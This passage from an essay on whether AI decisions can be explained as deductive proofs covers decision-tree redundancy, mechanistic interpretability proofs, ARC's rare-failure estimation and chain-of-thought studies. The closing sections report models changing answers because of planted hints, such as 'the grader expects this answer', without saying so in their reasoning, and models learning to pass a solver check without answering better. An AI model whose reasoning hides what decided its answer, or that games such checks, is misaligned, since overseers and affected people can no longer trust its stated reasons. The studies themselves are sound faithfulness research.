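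Rules also had different kinds of justification, which MYCIN didn't record. Some identified an organism by its properties, some rested on a cause, some on a definition, and some on common knowledge. The rule that a male patient isn't pregnant is of this last kind, and it is enough to explain John Jones's case. Other conditions only prevented silly questions. For instance, a rule about alcoholics first checked that the patient was over 17, so that MYCIN wouldn't ask whether a small child drank. MYCIN's explanations listed this condition beside the medical ones without marking the difference.

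Clancey saw no natural limit to how far one could expand a rule, since the account of tetracycline soon leads to chemical bonds. He suggested stopping at an idea the student already accepts, such as "undesirable body change". This is sensible for teaching, but it doesn't prove the rule. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), he went further and described the justifications themselves as rationales written after the fact, which help people understand and improve a rule without proving it correct. He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but decided that a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

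### When an explanation was a proof

In the 1980s some researchers used the word "explanation" for a proof that an example falls under a concept. In *Explanation-Based Generalization*, Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986) brought together several methods that learn a general rule from a single example by first proving that the example falls under the concept.

Suppose a bank's written policy is to approve every application where the loan is secured and the income is steady. A guarantor or a pledged house makes a loan secured, and a permanent job or a pension makes an income steady. One applicant has a guarantor, a permanent job, no credit history and a red car. The program proves from the policy that the bank approves her. It then replaces her name in the proof with "any applicant" and obtains the rule that the bank approves everyone with a guarantor and a permanent job. The rule leaves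 out credit history and cars because the proof didn't use them. Dowek would recognise this as a generic argument applied to a case.

The policy already entailed the new rule, so the example added no information about the world. It only showed which of the policy's many consequences was worth writing down. This can still be useful because, as Murdock (1997) notes in a summary of the paper, reasoning directly from a complete theory may take too much computation, while the specialised rule is easy to apply.

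The method requires a theory from which the answer follows. A bank has such a theory for its own approvals, because it wrote the policy. It has only past loans to go on when predicting repayment. If it makes up a theory of repayment, that theory is another inductive bias it would have to justify.

### The loan model as a tree

Other programs learn readable rules from data without any such theory. The most familiar result is a decision tree, which asks one question at a time until it reaches a verdict. The lender's model approves exactly the applicants with at least two yes answers, so we can redraw it as a tree that asks about the credit history first, then the guarantor and, where necessary, the job. It has six paths:

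| Answers along the path | Verdict | Unnecessary test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no history, no guarantor | refuse | none |
| no history, guarantor, no job | refuse | guarantor |
| no history, guarantor, job (our applicant) | approve | credit history |
| history, guarantor | approve | none |
| history, no guarantor, job | approve | guarantor |
| history, no guarantor, no job | refuse | credit history |

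Our applicant's path is a valid derivation of her approval. It has a rule, three facts and a conclusion, and is much shorter than the ten lines of arithmetic. But if the lender reads it out to her, he will be telling her that the model approved her because she has no credit history, has a guarantor and has a permanent job. Having no credit history is not a reason to approve her, and she might conclude that getting one would hurt her next application.

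Changing the order of the questions doesn't solve the problem. Whichever feature the tree tests first, some applicant answers no to that question and yes to the other two. Her path has to include all three questions, although the two yes answers are enough to determine the decision. In any tree for this model, half of the eight kinds of applicant get a path with an unnecessary test.

A path can contain many more unnecessary tests than this. Suppose a lender approves anyone who owns at least one of 20 kinds of asset, and its decision tree tests for them one by one. The path for an applicant who owns only the last kind has 20 tests, 19 of them unnecessary.

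### Measuring the redundancy

In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) measured how common this is. They trained decision trees on public data sets with two programs, ITI and IAI, and took each case's path as the explanation a reader would naturally give. They then used a solver to remove tests from the path until the remaining tests formed an abductive explanation. Redundancy is the share of tests removed.

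On many data sets, some paths had no redundancy. On the worst data set for IAI's trees, paths averaged about 60% redundancy, and ITI's trees did worse. Some individual paths were between 80% and 100% redundant. IAI's trees were at most eight tests deep, so at 60% redundancy even the longest path would shrink to about three tests. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also checked by hand a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease and found that at least 10 of the 19 tests on one path were unnecessary.

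They studied decision lists too, where a program tries rules in order and applies the first one that fits. The lender's model makes a neat list:

1. If the applicant has neither a guarantor nor a permanent job, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if she has both, approve.
3. Otherwise, if she has a long credit history, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

The second rule applies to our applicant, and its only conditions are the guarantor and the job. But when the third rule in the list approves someone, a correct explanation must cite his guarantor or his job, whichever he has, as well as his credit history. His credit history alone was not enough, because the first rule refuses people with a credit history who have neither a guarantor nor a job.

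Marques-Silva and Ignatiev therefore gave a simple way to explain a decision, which is to list the conditions of the rule that applied and add one failed condition from each earlier rule that would have given a different verdict. For the loan list, this always gives a minimal explanation. For lists trained on real data it often doesn't, partly because a later rule might have given the same verdict. On the worst data set, the explanations were on average about 50% redundant.

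The rules in a decision set have no order, so each rule can stand alone as a premise. But two rules with opposite verdicts may apply to the same person, or no rule may apply. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev knew of no learning method that prevents both problems, and they left decision sets out of their measurements.

They conclude that even readable models need a program to explain them. By their demanding standard, a model is comprehensible only if people can find a minimal explanation by inspection. Someone can follow a path of eight tests without knowing which ones matter. Redundant tests make parts of the derivation irrelevant, but every step is still valid. For these models, the solver needed only a small fraction of a second per case to remove the redundant tests.

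### Does readability cost accuracy?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in 2019. She argued that for high-stakes decisions we should stop explaining opaque models and use models that are their own explanation. An account that always agreed with an opaque model would be equivalent to it, so a simpler account must be wrong in some cases.

This is a strong argument against approximations of a whole model, such as a small tree that imitates a network. It doesn't apply to abductive explanations, which are simpler than the model and still exactly right because they cover only some of the inputs.

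Rudin also disputed the common view that readable models have to be less accurate. In her best-known example, a list of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev likewise report that trees deeper than six or eight questions were not significantly more accurate on their data, although they compared shallow trees only with deeper ones.

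Both findings are about tables whose columns mean something to people, and an image has no such columns. A rule about the brightness of one pixel in a mammogram would mean nothing to a reader, and it would stop working if the patient moved slightly. A readable chain of rules therefore needs something else to turn the image into words first.

### Networks with rules attached

In one approach, a network makes the prediction and a second program supplies the logic. In *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2018) fed a network yes/no features defined in logic, such as whether a molecule contains a particular ring. They required an explanation to be a rule that, together with background knowledge, entails the predicted label.

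Srinivasan and colleagues illustrate this with a classic puzzle about toy trains that travel east or west. A possible explanation for why a train goes east is that it has a short car and a closed car, and every train with both goes east. They treat entailment as necessary but not sufficient, because one can always get it by listing every feature of the train and declaring that all trains with those features go east. They also check how often a rule agrees with the network on similar cases, and prefer rules that use concepts an expert considers relevant.

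The network still makes every prediction, so its accuracy doesn't change. But the rule only approximates the network, which never used it, and the rule may not hold for the network's predictions on cases further away. The derivation is valid, but its first premise has the same weakness as an anchor with exceptions.

### Checking a forest against "banking laws"

The system in *Nomological Deductive Reasoning for Trustworthy, Human-Readable, and Actionable AI Outputs* (Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino, 2025) is based on Hempel's D-N model. It holds a set of written laws about a field. A statistical model makes a prediction, and a reasoning program checks whether the prediction follows from the laws and the facts of the case. If it does, the user gets the laws as an explanation. If it doesn't, the user gets a warning.

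They tested it on the German credit data, which list 20 features for each of 1,000 applicants. They wrote 15 laws, trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on 700 applicants, and tried the system on the other 300. They report 97% accuracy. At least one law covered each of the 300 predictions, and all the predictions agreed with the laws.

The accuracy is hard to believe. In these data 70% of applicants are good credit risks, and standard models usually get between 75% and 80% right. Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino don't report the forest's accuracy without the laws, so we can't tell what the laws contributed.

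The perfect agreement means that the laws also imply the model's mistakes. At 97% accuracy, about nine of the 300 predictions were wrong. A sound deduction can't have a false conclusion, so if every prediction follows from the laws and the facts, at least one of the laws is false.

Under one law, anyone with more than two existing loans is a high risk. Under another, anyone who owns property is not. An applicant with three loans and a house is therefore both a high risk and not a high risk, and since contradictory premises entail every statement, either verdict about her can be validly deduced. Under a third law, a loan of more than 12 months is not a high risk, but in the German data the bad credits had longer loans, about 25 months on average compared with 19 for the good ones. Some other laws establish only that a fact has a "slight positive impact", from which neither verdict follows.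 Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino acknowledge that their system can't yet handle conflicting or uncertain rules, and they haven't yet tested the explanations on users.

The paper describes two stages, in which the forest makes a prediction and the laws are applied afterwards. "Because, based on banking laws, the loan runs for more than 12 months" is therefore a justification that fits the prediction, but the forest may have relied on something else. A European lender would have trouble presenting this justification as the procedure it "actually applied", which the Court of Justice requires it to explain.

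Still, we can find these faults only because we can read the laws. One law favours applicants who are not foreign workers, and another favours those with certain marital statuses. A forest could learn the same preferences from the data without anyone noticing. As Dowek said, a customer whose bank cites eye colour would at least know what to object to.

### "The image shows a mass"

Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with logic. In many of them, a network classifies the input and a program applies rules to the resulting labels. A standard exercise is to add two handwritten digits. The network labels the first as 3 and the second as 5, and the program deduces that the sum is 8. That sum follows from the labels, but it is wrong if the first digit was actually an 8.

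A system for mammograms could work the same way:

1. Every patient whose image shows a mass with a spiky outline needs a biopsy.
2. This image shows a mass with a spiky outline.
3. So this patient needs a biopsy.

Line 2 comes from the network, and nothing in the derivation supports it. We could replace it with the statement that the network outputs "mass with a spiky outline", which does follow from the weights and the pixels, though deriving it would take billions of lines. But then line 3 no longer follows, because line 1 is about masses, not the network's outputs. For line 3 to follow, we would have to add that the network's outputs are always right, which is as false as "everyone the model approves repays".

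Some systems attach a probability to line 2 and carry it through to the conclusion. This makes the uncertainty explicit, but the result is again a probability for the patient, not a deduction that she needs a biopsy.

The rules do put the doubtful part into a sentence that a person can check. A radiologist can look at the image and see whether there is a mass with a spiky outline, even though she can't survey the network's arithmetic. If there isn't one, she can reject line 2 and keep the rule in line 1. That rule, like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, rests on medical evidence outside the program, and only records of what happened to such patients can show whether it is right.

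## Can a network's inner workings be turned into a shorter proof?

In the biopsy example, a network supplied line 2, and nobody could say how it had reached that line. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a trained network's weights which algorithm it carries out. They look for patterns in the weights or in the numbers that pass between layers, guess what a pattern does, and test the guess by switching off that part of the network. A guess can pass such tests and still be incomplete or wrong.

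*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a harder test. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove almost as much in far fewer steps, just as someone who knows the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 can add up the numbers from 1 to 100 without doing 99 additions.

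### The largest of four numbers

They tried this on 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Each has about 8,300 parameters, reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and has to return the largest. The networks average 99.92% accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

These transformers have only one layer, which does an operation called attention. It gives each of the four numbers a share of a total of 1, and then takes an average of what it reads from them, weighted by those shares. Gross and colleagues found the same mechanism in all 151 networks:

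- A number's share grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, so 21 gets 3.4 times as much as 20.
- The layer copies what it reads. Whichever number has a large share gets a high score, and the network returns the number with the highest score.

The hardest sequences for this mechanism are ones like 20, 20, 20, 21. Each 20 gets about 0.29 times as much attention as the 21, so the three together get 0.87 times as much. The 21 therefore gets 53% of the attention, a narrow majority.

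This describes the networks well but leaves some things out. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, though only about 0.01% of sequences have a maximum that low. A number's position in the sequence affects its share a little. A direct path around the attention step also adds small amounts to the scores. A proof has to show that these effects never change the answer, or else make no claim about the sequences where they might.

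### Proofs of different lengths

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and needs no understanding at all.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention averages its inputs. For example, if the network gives the right answer for every sequence made up of 40, 5 and a final 9, and for every sequence made up of 40, 12 and a final 9, then it must also give the right answer for 40, 5, 12, 9. So it's enough to check triples of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 of those.

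A still shorter proof checks only pairs. The shares hardly depend on which number comes last, and they grow steadily with a number's size, so a program can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Numbers left unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 99.9% | 141 trillion | 1 billion |
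| Triples | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Pairs | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Pairs, without the trick described below | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The last column shows how many numbers one would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely, if the account of the mechanism is right. For brute force, these are the scores for each possible answer to each sequence. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and the shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers to look up.

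The guarantee falls from 95% to 70% although the networks are the same, because the pairs proof assumes the worst possible value for anything it doesn't calculate. The guarantee depends a great deal on how these worst cases are taken. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two parts, −*y* and *y* plus an error of at most 0.1 in either direction, where *y* can be anything from 0 to 5. The lead can't fall below −0.1, because the *y*'s cancel. But if we take the worst case of each part separately, we use *y* = 5 in the first and *y* = 0 in the second, and get −5.1. Moving the *y* from the second part into the first before taking worst cases brings back −0.1. Someone has to know that the second part depends mostly on *y* to think of doing this, and here that knowledge doubled the guarantee.

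For every sequence one of these proofs covers, there is a valid derivation that the network returns the largest number. The derivation uses general statements about the network, much as Dowek wants, and it shows that the answer is *correct*, which no derivation could do for the loan or the mammogram. This is possible only because "the largest of four numbers" has an exact definition that can go into the premises, while nobody has such a definition of a borrower who will repay.

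### Truer accounts give better guarantees

According to the account, only a number's size affects its share of attention. If this were exactly true, the 64 × 64 table of attention scores would have the same pattern in every row. In the trained networks, this main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the ratio varies between networks. Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same length across networks and found higher guarantees where the main pattern was more dominant. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee. This is a moderate correlation on one toy task, but we would expect it if the guarantee measures how faithful the account is.

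The biggest obstacle was what they call structureless errors. The table of attention scores is a product of several smaller tables of weights. Replacing the full table with its main pattern causes only a small error. Replacing each smaller table with its own main pattern would save more work, but then the proof has to allow for the worst way the small errors could combine. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

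Suppose the right answer leads by 5, and 100 parts of the network are each off by 0.1 in one direction or the other. The errors add up to 10, more than the lead, if they all point the same way, but typically to only about 1 if their directions are random. A proof has to allow for the full 10 unless someone can show why the errors don't line up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why they don't.

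### Two accounts of the same network

A guarantee can also help to choose between rival accounts. Two groups of researchers studied networks that take two rearrangements, such as swapping the first two of five cards and then reversing the whole row, and find the single rearrangement that gives the same result. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs to combine. Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such a network turns each rearrangement into a table of numbers and multiplies the tables. Stander and colleagues concluded in 2024 that its units sort rearrangements into families, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place.

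Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. In a typical case, the weights contain five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space, and rearranging the five objects just rearranges the arrows. A network that used the arrows perfectly would treat all 14,400 pairs alike, so running it once would settle its accuracy on every pair. The proof therefore checks this idealised network with a single run, then puts a limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. Wherever the right answer's lead in the idealised scores is larger than that limit, the real network must be right too.

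They tried the proof on 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The average guarantee was 50.4%, but about half the networks got a guarantee close to 100% and about half got 0%. The account of Stander and colleagues gave 0% for every network.

The failures were informative. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 deviated from the arrow account, for example by leaving out some pairs of arrows. For the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Switching parts off was a weaker test, because when Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments on a network for which the families account can't be right, the results still supported that account.

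However, a low guarantee is weaker evidence than a high one, because someone has to turn the informal account into a proof by hand and may be more pessimistic than necessary. Wu and colleagues accept that the families account contains real observations, although they got no guarantee from it.

They also mention a study of clock arithmetic (where 9 + 5 = 2) by Yip and colleagues, in which the network's units approximate the area under a curve by adding up slices. Knowing this makes it possible to prove a limit on the network's error with an amount of computation that grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. All of these networks have one layer and do exact mathematical tasks. Brute force would have been feasible for each of them, so the reduction in computation matters only if it carries over to networks where brute force isn't feasible.

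### Presuming independence

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way to get past the structureless errors is to consider the typical case instead of the worst case. They point to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* by Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), who all worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that also funded Gross and colleagues' project.

The presumption of independence is a rule for guessing. If we have estimated the probabilities of two things and know of no relation between them, we treat them as independent and multiply the probabilities. If we later notice a relation, we revise the estimate.

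Prime numbers are a good place to try it. There are 25 primes up to 100, so a random number up to 100 has a 1/4 chance of being prime. Suppose we want to estimate how many numbers *x* up to 100 have both *x* and *x* + 2 prime. If we presume independence, each *x* has a chance of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, which gives about 6. But every prime except 2 is odd, and if *x* is odd, *x* + 2 is too, which doubles the chance that *x* + 2 is prime. Some other relations lower the chance. According to Christiano and colleagues, all the known corrections together raise such estimates by about 30%, which brings ours to 8. The actual number of pairs is 8, from 3 and 5 to 71 and 73.

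For the same question about *x* and *x* + 1, the first estimate is again about 6, but the right answer is 1, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. Applied to all numbers, the uncorrected argument gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes. So the probabilities don't include the risk that we have overlooked a relation.

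The same rule applies to the 100 small errors. If their directions are independent, like coin tosses, the chance that they wipe out a lead of 5 is about 1 in 3.5 million. This estimate is a real gain, because a proof gave us nothing here. But if someone then finds that all 100 parts respond to the same feature of the input and always err in the same direction as one another, the chance rises to about 1 in 2.

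### What the heuristic argument gives up

Christiano and colleagues stress that the presumption of independence is the only step in their examples that isn't ordinary deduction. A heuristic argument about a network can still have explicit premises, explicit steps from the weights and a finite length, but it doesn't meet the ideal's second requirement, that every step be valid. Accounting for one overlooked relation can change a heuristic estimate from 1 in 3.5 million to 1 in 2.

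As with a learner's inductive bias, adding "the errors are independent" as a premise would make the argument valid, but probably not sound. For a network with fixed weights, independence is a definite mathematical claim that is almost never exactly true, so it is more useful to ask whether it is close enough to the truth.

A proof-checking program either accepts a proof or rejects it, and a rejection leaves the question open. Christiano and colleagues want a program that always gives a best estimate based on every argument offered so far. They listed six properties it should have. For example, its estimates should be consistent with the proofs it is given, and hearing the same argument twice shouldn't change its estimate. In 2022 they knew of no program that had all six. They also don't expect every good argument to improve the estimate, since a true consideration on one side can make it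 worse until someone finds an offsetting one.

ARC sharply distinguishes this approach from testing the network on a random sample. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) gives roughly this example. A network takes 20 yes/no inputs, which have about a million possible combinations, and outputs 0 or 1. Based on the only argument we have so far, we estimate that its average output is 0. We then run it on 100 of the combinations and get 1 every time. A statistician would conclude that the network nearly always returns 1. ARC's "mechanistic" estimator would include those 100 results but still assume 0 for the rest, giving an average of about 0.0001. Its estimate would move to 1 only if someone supplied a reason based on the network's structure.

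In this case the statistician is almost certainly closer to the truth. ARC accepts that because it wants to estimate the chance of disasters too rare to appear in any sample. A failure that needs three unrelated faults, each with a probability of one in a million, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing it once would take about 10¹⁸ random runs, but estimating each fault separately and multiplying the results would take only a few million.

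### What ARC has shown so far

The main result of *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) is a method for estimating the average output of ordinary feedforward networks with random, untrained weights without running them on any input. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs, then works through the network, calculating the approximate averages, spreads and correlations of the numbers in each layer from those in the layer before. For example, if a unit's total *z* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of max(0, *z*) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

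ARC tested the program on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and about 330,000 weights. At some levels of accuracy, it needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations that sampling did. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that it often took longer to run, though, because nobody had optimised the code for the hardware. The program did especially well on rare events. Testing on *N* random inputs is nearly useless for an event much rarer than 1 in *N*, but with a similar number of operations the program sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in *N* to within 30%.

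A theorem supports this method for networks of fixed depth that use polynomials in place of max(0, *z*). It bounds the method's squared error on average over all random choices of weights, so the estimate for a particular network can still be off.

The method relies on the weights being random, which they no longer are after training. ARC's results on trained networks are for far smaller networks. *AlgZoo*, which ARC published in January 2026, is a collection of tiny networks, some of which are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

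| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | How far ARC got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of 2 numbers | 10 | nearly 100% | fully understood |
| List of 3 numbers | 32 | 98.5% | more or less understood |
| List of 10 numbers | 432 | 95.3% | not understood |

The researchers derived from the 10-parameter network's weights that it should fail on about one in 13,000 lists, very close to the measured rate. They could then write better weights by hand that gave a network that never fails. In the 432-parameter network, they worked out what 5 of the 16 units do. One keeps track of the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other 11 have too many connections to separate, and the small inaccuracies in the account add up, as they did for Gross and colleagues. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by sampling.

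Other attempts on trained networks have had mixed results. *Low probability estimation* describes earlier tests on language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals beat plain random sampling but lost to more sophisticated methods that only ran the models. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but no complete solution, on networks where only the last layer is trained. Michael Winer of ARC wrote in June 2026 that they didn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of the structure that training creates, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

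The largest trained network that ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters, while the mammogram-grading network has more than 11 million.

### Is there always something to find?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more hopeful in *Evaluating Explanations*. (Jaburi also worked on the rearrangement networks.) They defend the "Explanatory View" that a trained network contains implicit explanations of its own behaviour. They argue that a network has to exploit regularities to do well on cases outside its training data, and that it does this by developing internal structures that compress information about the world. The interpreter's job is to uncover those structures. An account of them must refer to things that exist in the network, trace a step-by-step causal chain and make predictions that could turn out false.

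Many accounts can meet these conditions, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also list virtues for choosing between them, including simplicity and the unification of many observations. Another virtue, taken directly from Hempel and Oppenheim, is that an explanation should appeal to general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers have neglected this virtue, and they hope for universal principles that hold across networks. They consider compact proofs promising because such proofs take account of many of the virtues at once. For example, a proof's length measures simplicity and its guarantee measures accuracy.

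The argument from compression gives us reason to expect some structure in any network that does well on new cases, but not to expect that the structure accounts for everything the network does. ARC describes a circuit that reads 100 yes/no inputs, of which only 10 affect the output. By chance, it returns 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those 10. Knowing that only 10 inputs matter is useful, because it reduces the number of combinations to check from 2^100 to 1,024. But the 49% has no explanation beyond the list of 1,024 cases, just as there was nothing more to say about 7,678 × 3,706.

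Such leftovers can't be rare among functions in general. With 20 yes/no inputs, there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ ways to assign a verdict to every combination, but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than a million bits. So almost all of these functions have no description much shorter than the complete table of verdicts. But training doesn't pick functions at random, and a network with 432 parameters is itself a fairly short description of what it does. It is an open question how much shorter than the network an account can be. ARC expects that in general it may be as long as the network and just as unreadable, and plans to give it to an algorithm instead of a person. That could produce good estimates of how often a model fails, but it would help a patient who asks about her mammogram no more than the 3.6 billion lines would.

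A short account may also exist without anyone being able to find it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of the scrambled code reveals anything beyond the program's output for each input. Winer points out that studying a finished network would be hopeless if its weights were scrambled this way. ARC therefore wants to follow the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms, but a lender that buys a finished model has no such record.

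## Are a language model's written reasoning steps such a chain?

Nobody has yet turned the inner workings of a large network into a readable proof, but a language model can write out reasons. If a lender asks one whether to approve an applicant, it will usually write several steps in English before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text is finite, it ends with the answer, and each step seems to follow from the ones before, so it appears to meet the deductive ideal.

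A written reasoning step can be invalid. Suppose the lender asks a language model to apply the four-parameter formula to our applicant. The model writes that 2 + 2 = 5, that 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, that 2.5 is above 0, and that the answer is therefore "approve". This is the correct answer even though the first step is wrong.

The text may also leave out what produced the answer. Suppose the applicant's file contains a note that the branch manager wants to approve the loan. The language model writes that the bank approves everyone with a guarantor and a permanent job, that she has both, and that the bank therefore approves her. This argument is sound. But if we change "approve" to "refuse" in the note, the model refuses her and cites her missing credit history. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what produced the output. Neither argument is faithful, because the note decided the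 outcome and neither mentions it.

### Checking the steps with a solver

A program can check whether the steps are valid if something first translates them into logic. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, describe a system that does this for ordinary English:

1. A language model translates a written step into a logical formula.
2. A solver checks whether the formula follows from what the chain has established so far, contradicts it, or does neither.
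3. If it does neither, the language model looks for a missing premise in the question, in a source document or in common sense. The solver then checks whether the step follows with that premise added.
4. If the step still doesn't follow, VeriCoT marks it as ungrounded. It also marks steps that contradict earlier ones and steps that it can't translate.

In their example, someone asks whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023.

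| Written step | Premise that supports it | Where the premise comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | the same statement | the question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | Nobody's age is more than the current year minus the year of birth. | common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies. | the source document |
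| So Charlie qualifies. | none needed | |

Feng and colleagues write that if the second step had said "at most 15", VeriCoT would report a contradiction. It would actually find only that the step doesn't follow, because a ten-year-old is both at most 15 and at most 18. A contradiction would require the further premise that someone born in 2005 was at least 17 in 2023. People easily overlook such gaps, which is a good reason to use a solver.

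They ran the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on three sets of questions.

| Questions | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those | Correct answers overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles with small sets of rules | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Most chains failed, usually because a step lacked support. When the system wasn't allowed to add premises, 3.3% of the chains passed for the puzzles, 2.9% for the biomedical questions and 0.6% for tax law. So the language model's chains almost never included every premise they needed.

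Passing is good evidence of a correct answer for the puzzles, where the rules contain nearly everything the solver needs. It is much weaker evidence for the biomedical questions, where about one in six of the passing chains ended in a wrong answer. Unless the answer key is wrong, each of those chains must contain a false premise or a bad translation. For tax law, another language model judged 84% of the common-sense premises acceptable. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove only that the formal version follows from the premises it found, not that the premises or the original text are correct.

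When they sent failed chains back to the model with the solver's feedback, the share of puzzle chains that passed rose from 45% to 60%, but the share of correct answers fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two sets, both shares rose, though the share of correct answers rose by only about a percentage point. Evidently, a language model can learn to write chains that pass without getting many more answers right.

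Charlie's benefit is a favourable case because a written rule and a few facts about him settle it. Suppose instead that a language model writes that our applicant has had the same job for six years, so she will repay. VeriCoT could supply the common-sense premise that people who have held a job that long repay their loans, and the chain would pass. That premise is false, as is likely for any premise that gets from an applicant's data to her future. The check is still useful because it lets the loan officer see the premise and reject it.

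### Did the steps produce the answer?

The true derivation of a language model's answer is the calculation carried out in its forward passes. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the written steps can affect the answer. Experiments are needed to show whether they affect it in the way the text suggests.

In one of the best-known experiments, Chen and co-authors (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hints and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

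Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. Hints in words caused 10,276 switches, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and varied a lot with the kind of hint.

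| Hint | Acknowledged |
| --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation. | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer. | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer. | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer. | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation. | 79.4% |

The rates also depend on how the reasoning is judged. A second method ran a keyword search first, then used a panel of three language models to judge only the cases where the search found nothing. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and 97.3% for the professor. If the reasoning mentions the professor but then supports his answer on other grounds, the keyword search counts it as faithful, while a judge may not. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's main test, nearly twice its rate in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints,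 possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. These percentages are therefore not fixed properties of a model.

A customer may see even less than these rates suggest. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Can reasoning be faithful without mentioning the hint?

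Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. A later version (2026) adds that hint tests are better at showing that reasoning is unfaithful than that it is faithful. A model's reasoning is unfaithful if it rarely mentions hints that changed the model's answers, but even if it usually mentions them, the other steps may have had no effect and the text may omit other causes.

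Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that written steps can be faithful even if they don't mention the hint. This is plausible for the steps that the text does contain, because leaving out one cause doesn't show that the stated causes had no effect. The manager's note might lead the language model to look at the guarantor and the job first, and those steps might then produce the approval.

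But the omission still matters to the applicant. Changing only the note reverses the verdict, so the note alone is a contrastive explanation of why the model approved her rather than refusing her. An argument that leaves out the note doesn't explain this, even if every step in it affected the output.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when the question is reversed, giving a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

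We can test whether a written step affects the answer by changing it and letting the language model continue. If the chain for our applicant contains "2 + 2 = 4", we can replace it with "2 + 2 = 1". If the model then computes 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 and refuses her, the step affected the answer. If it still approves her, the step may have had no effect, or the model may have corrected the error without writing the correction down.

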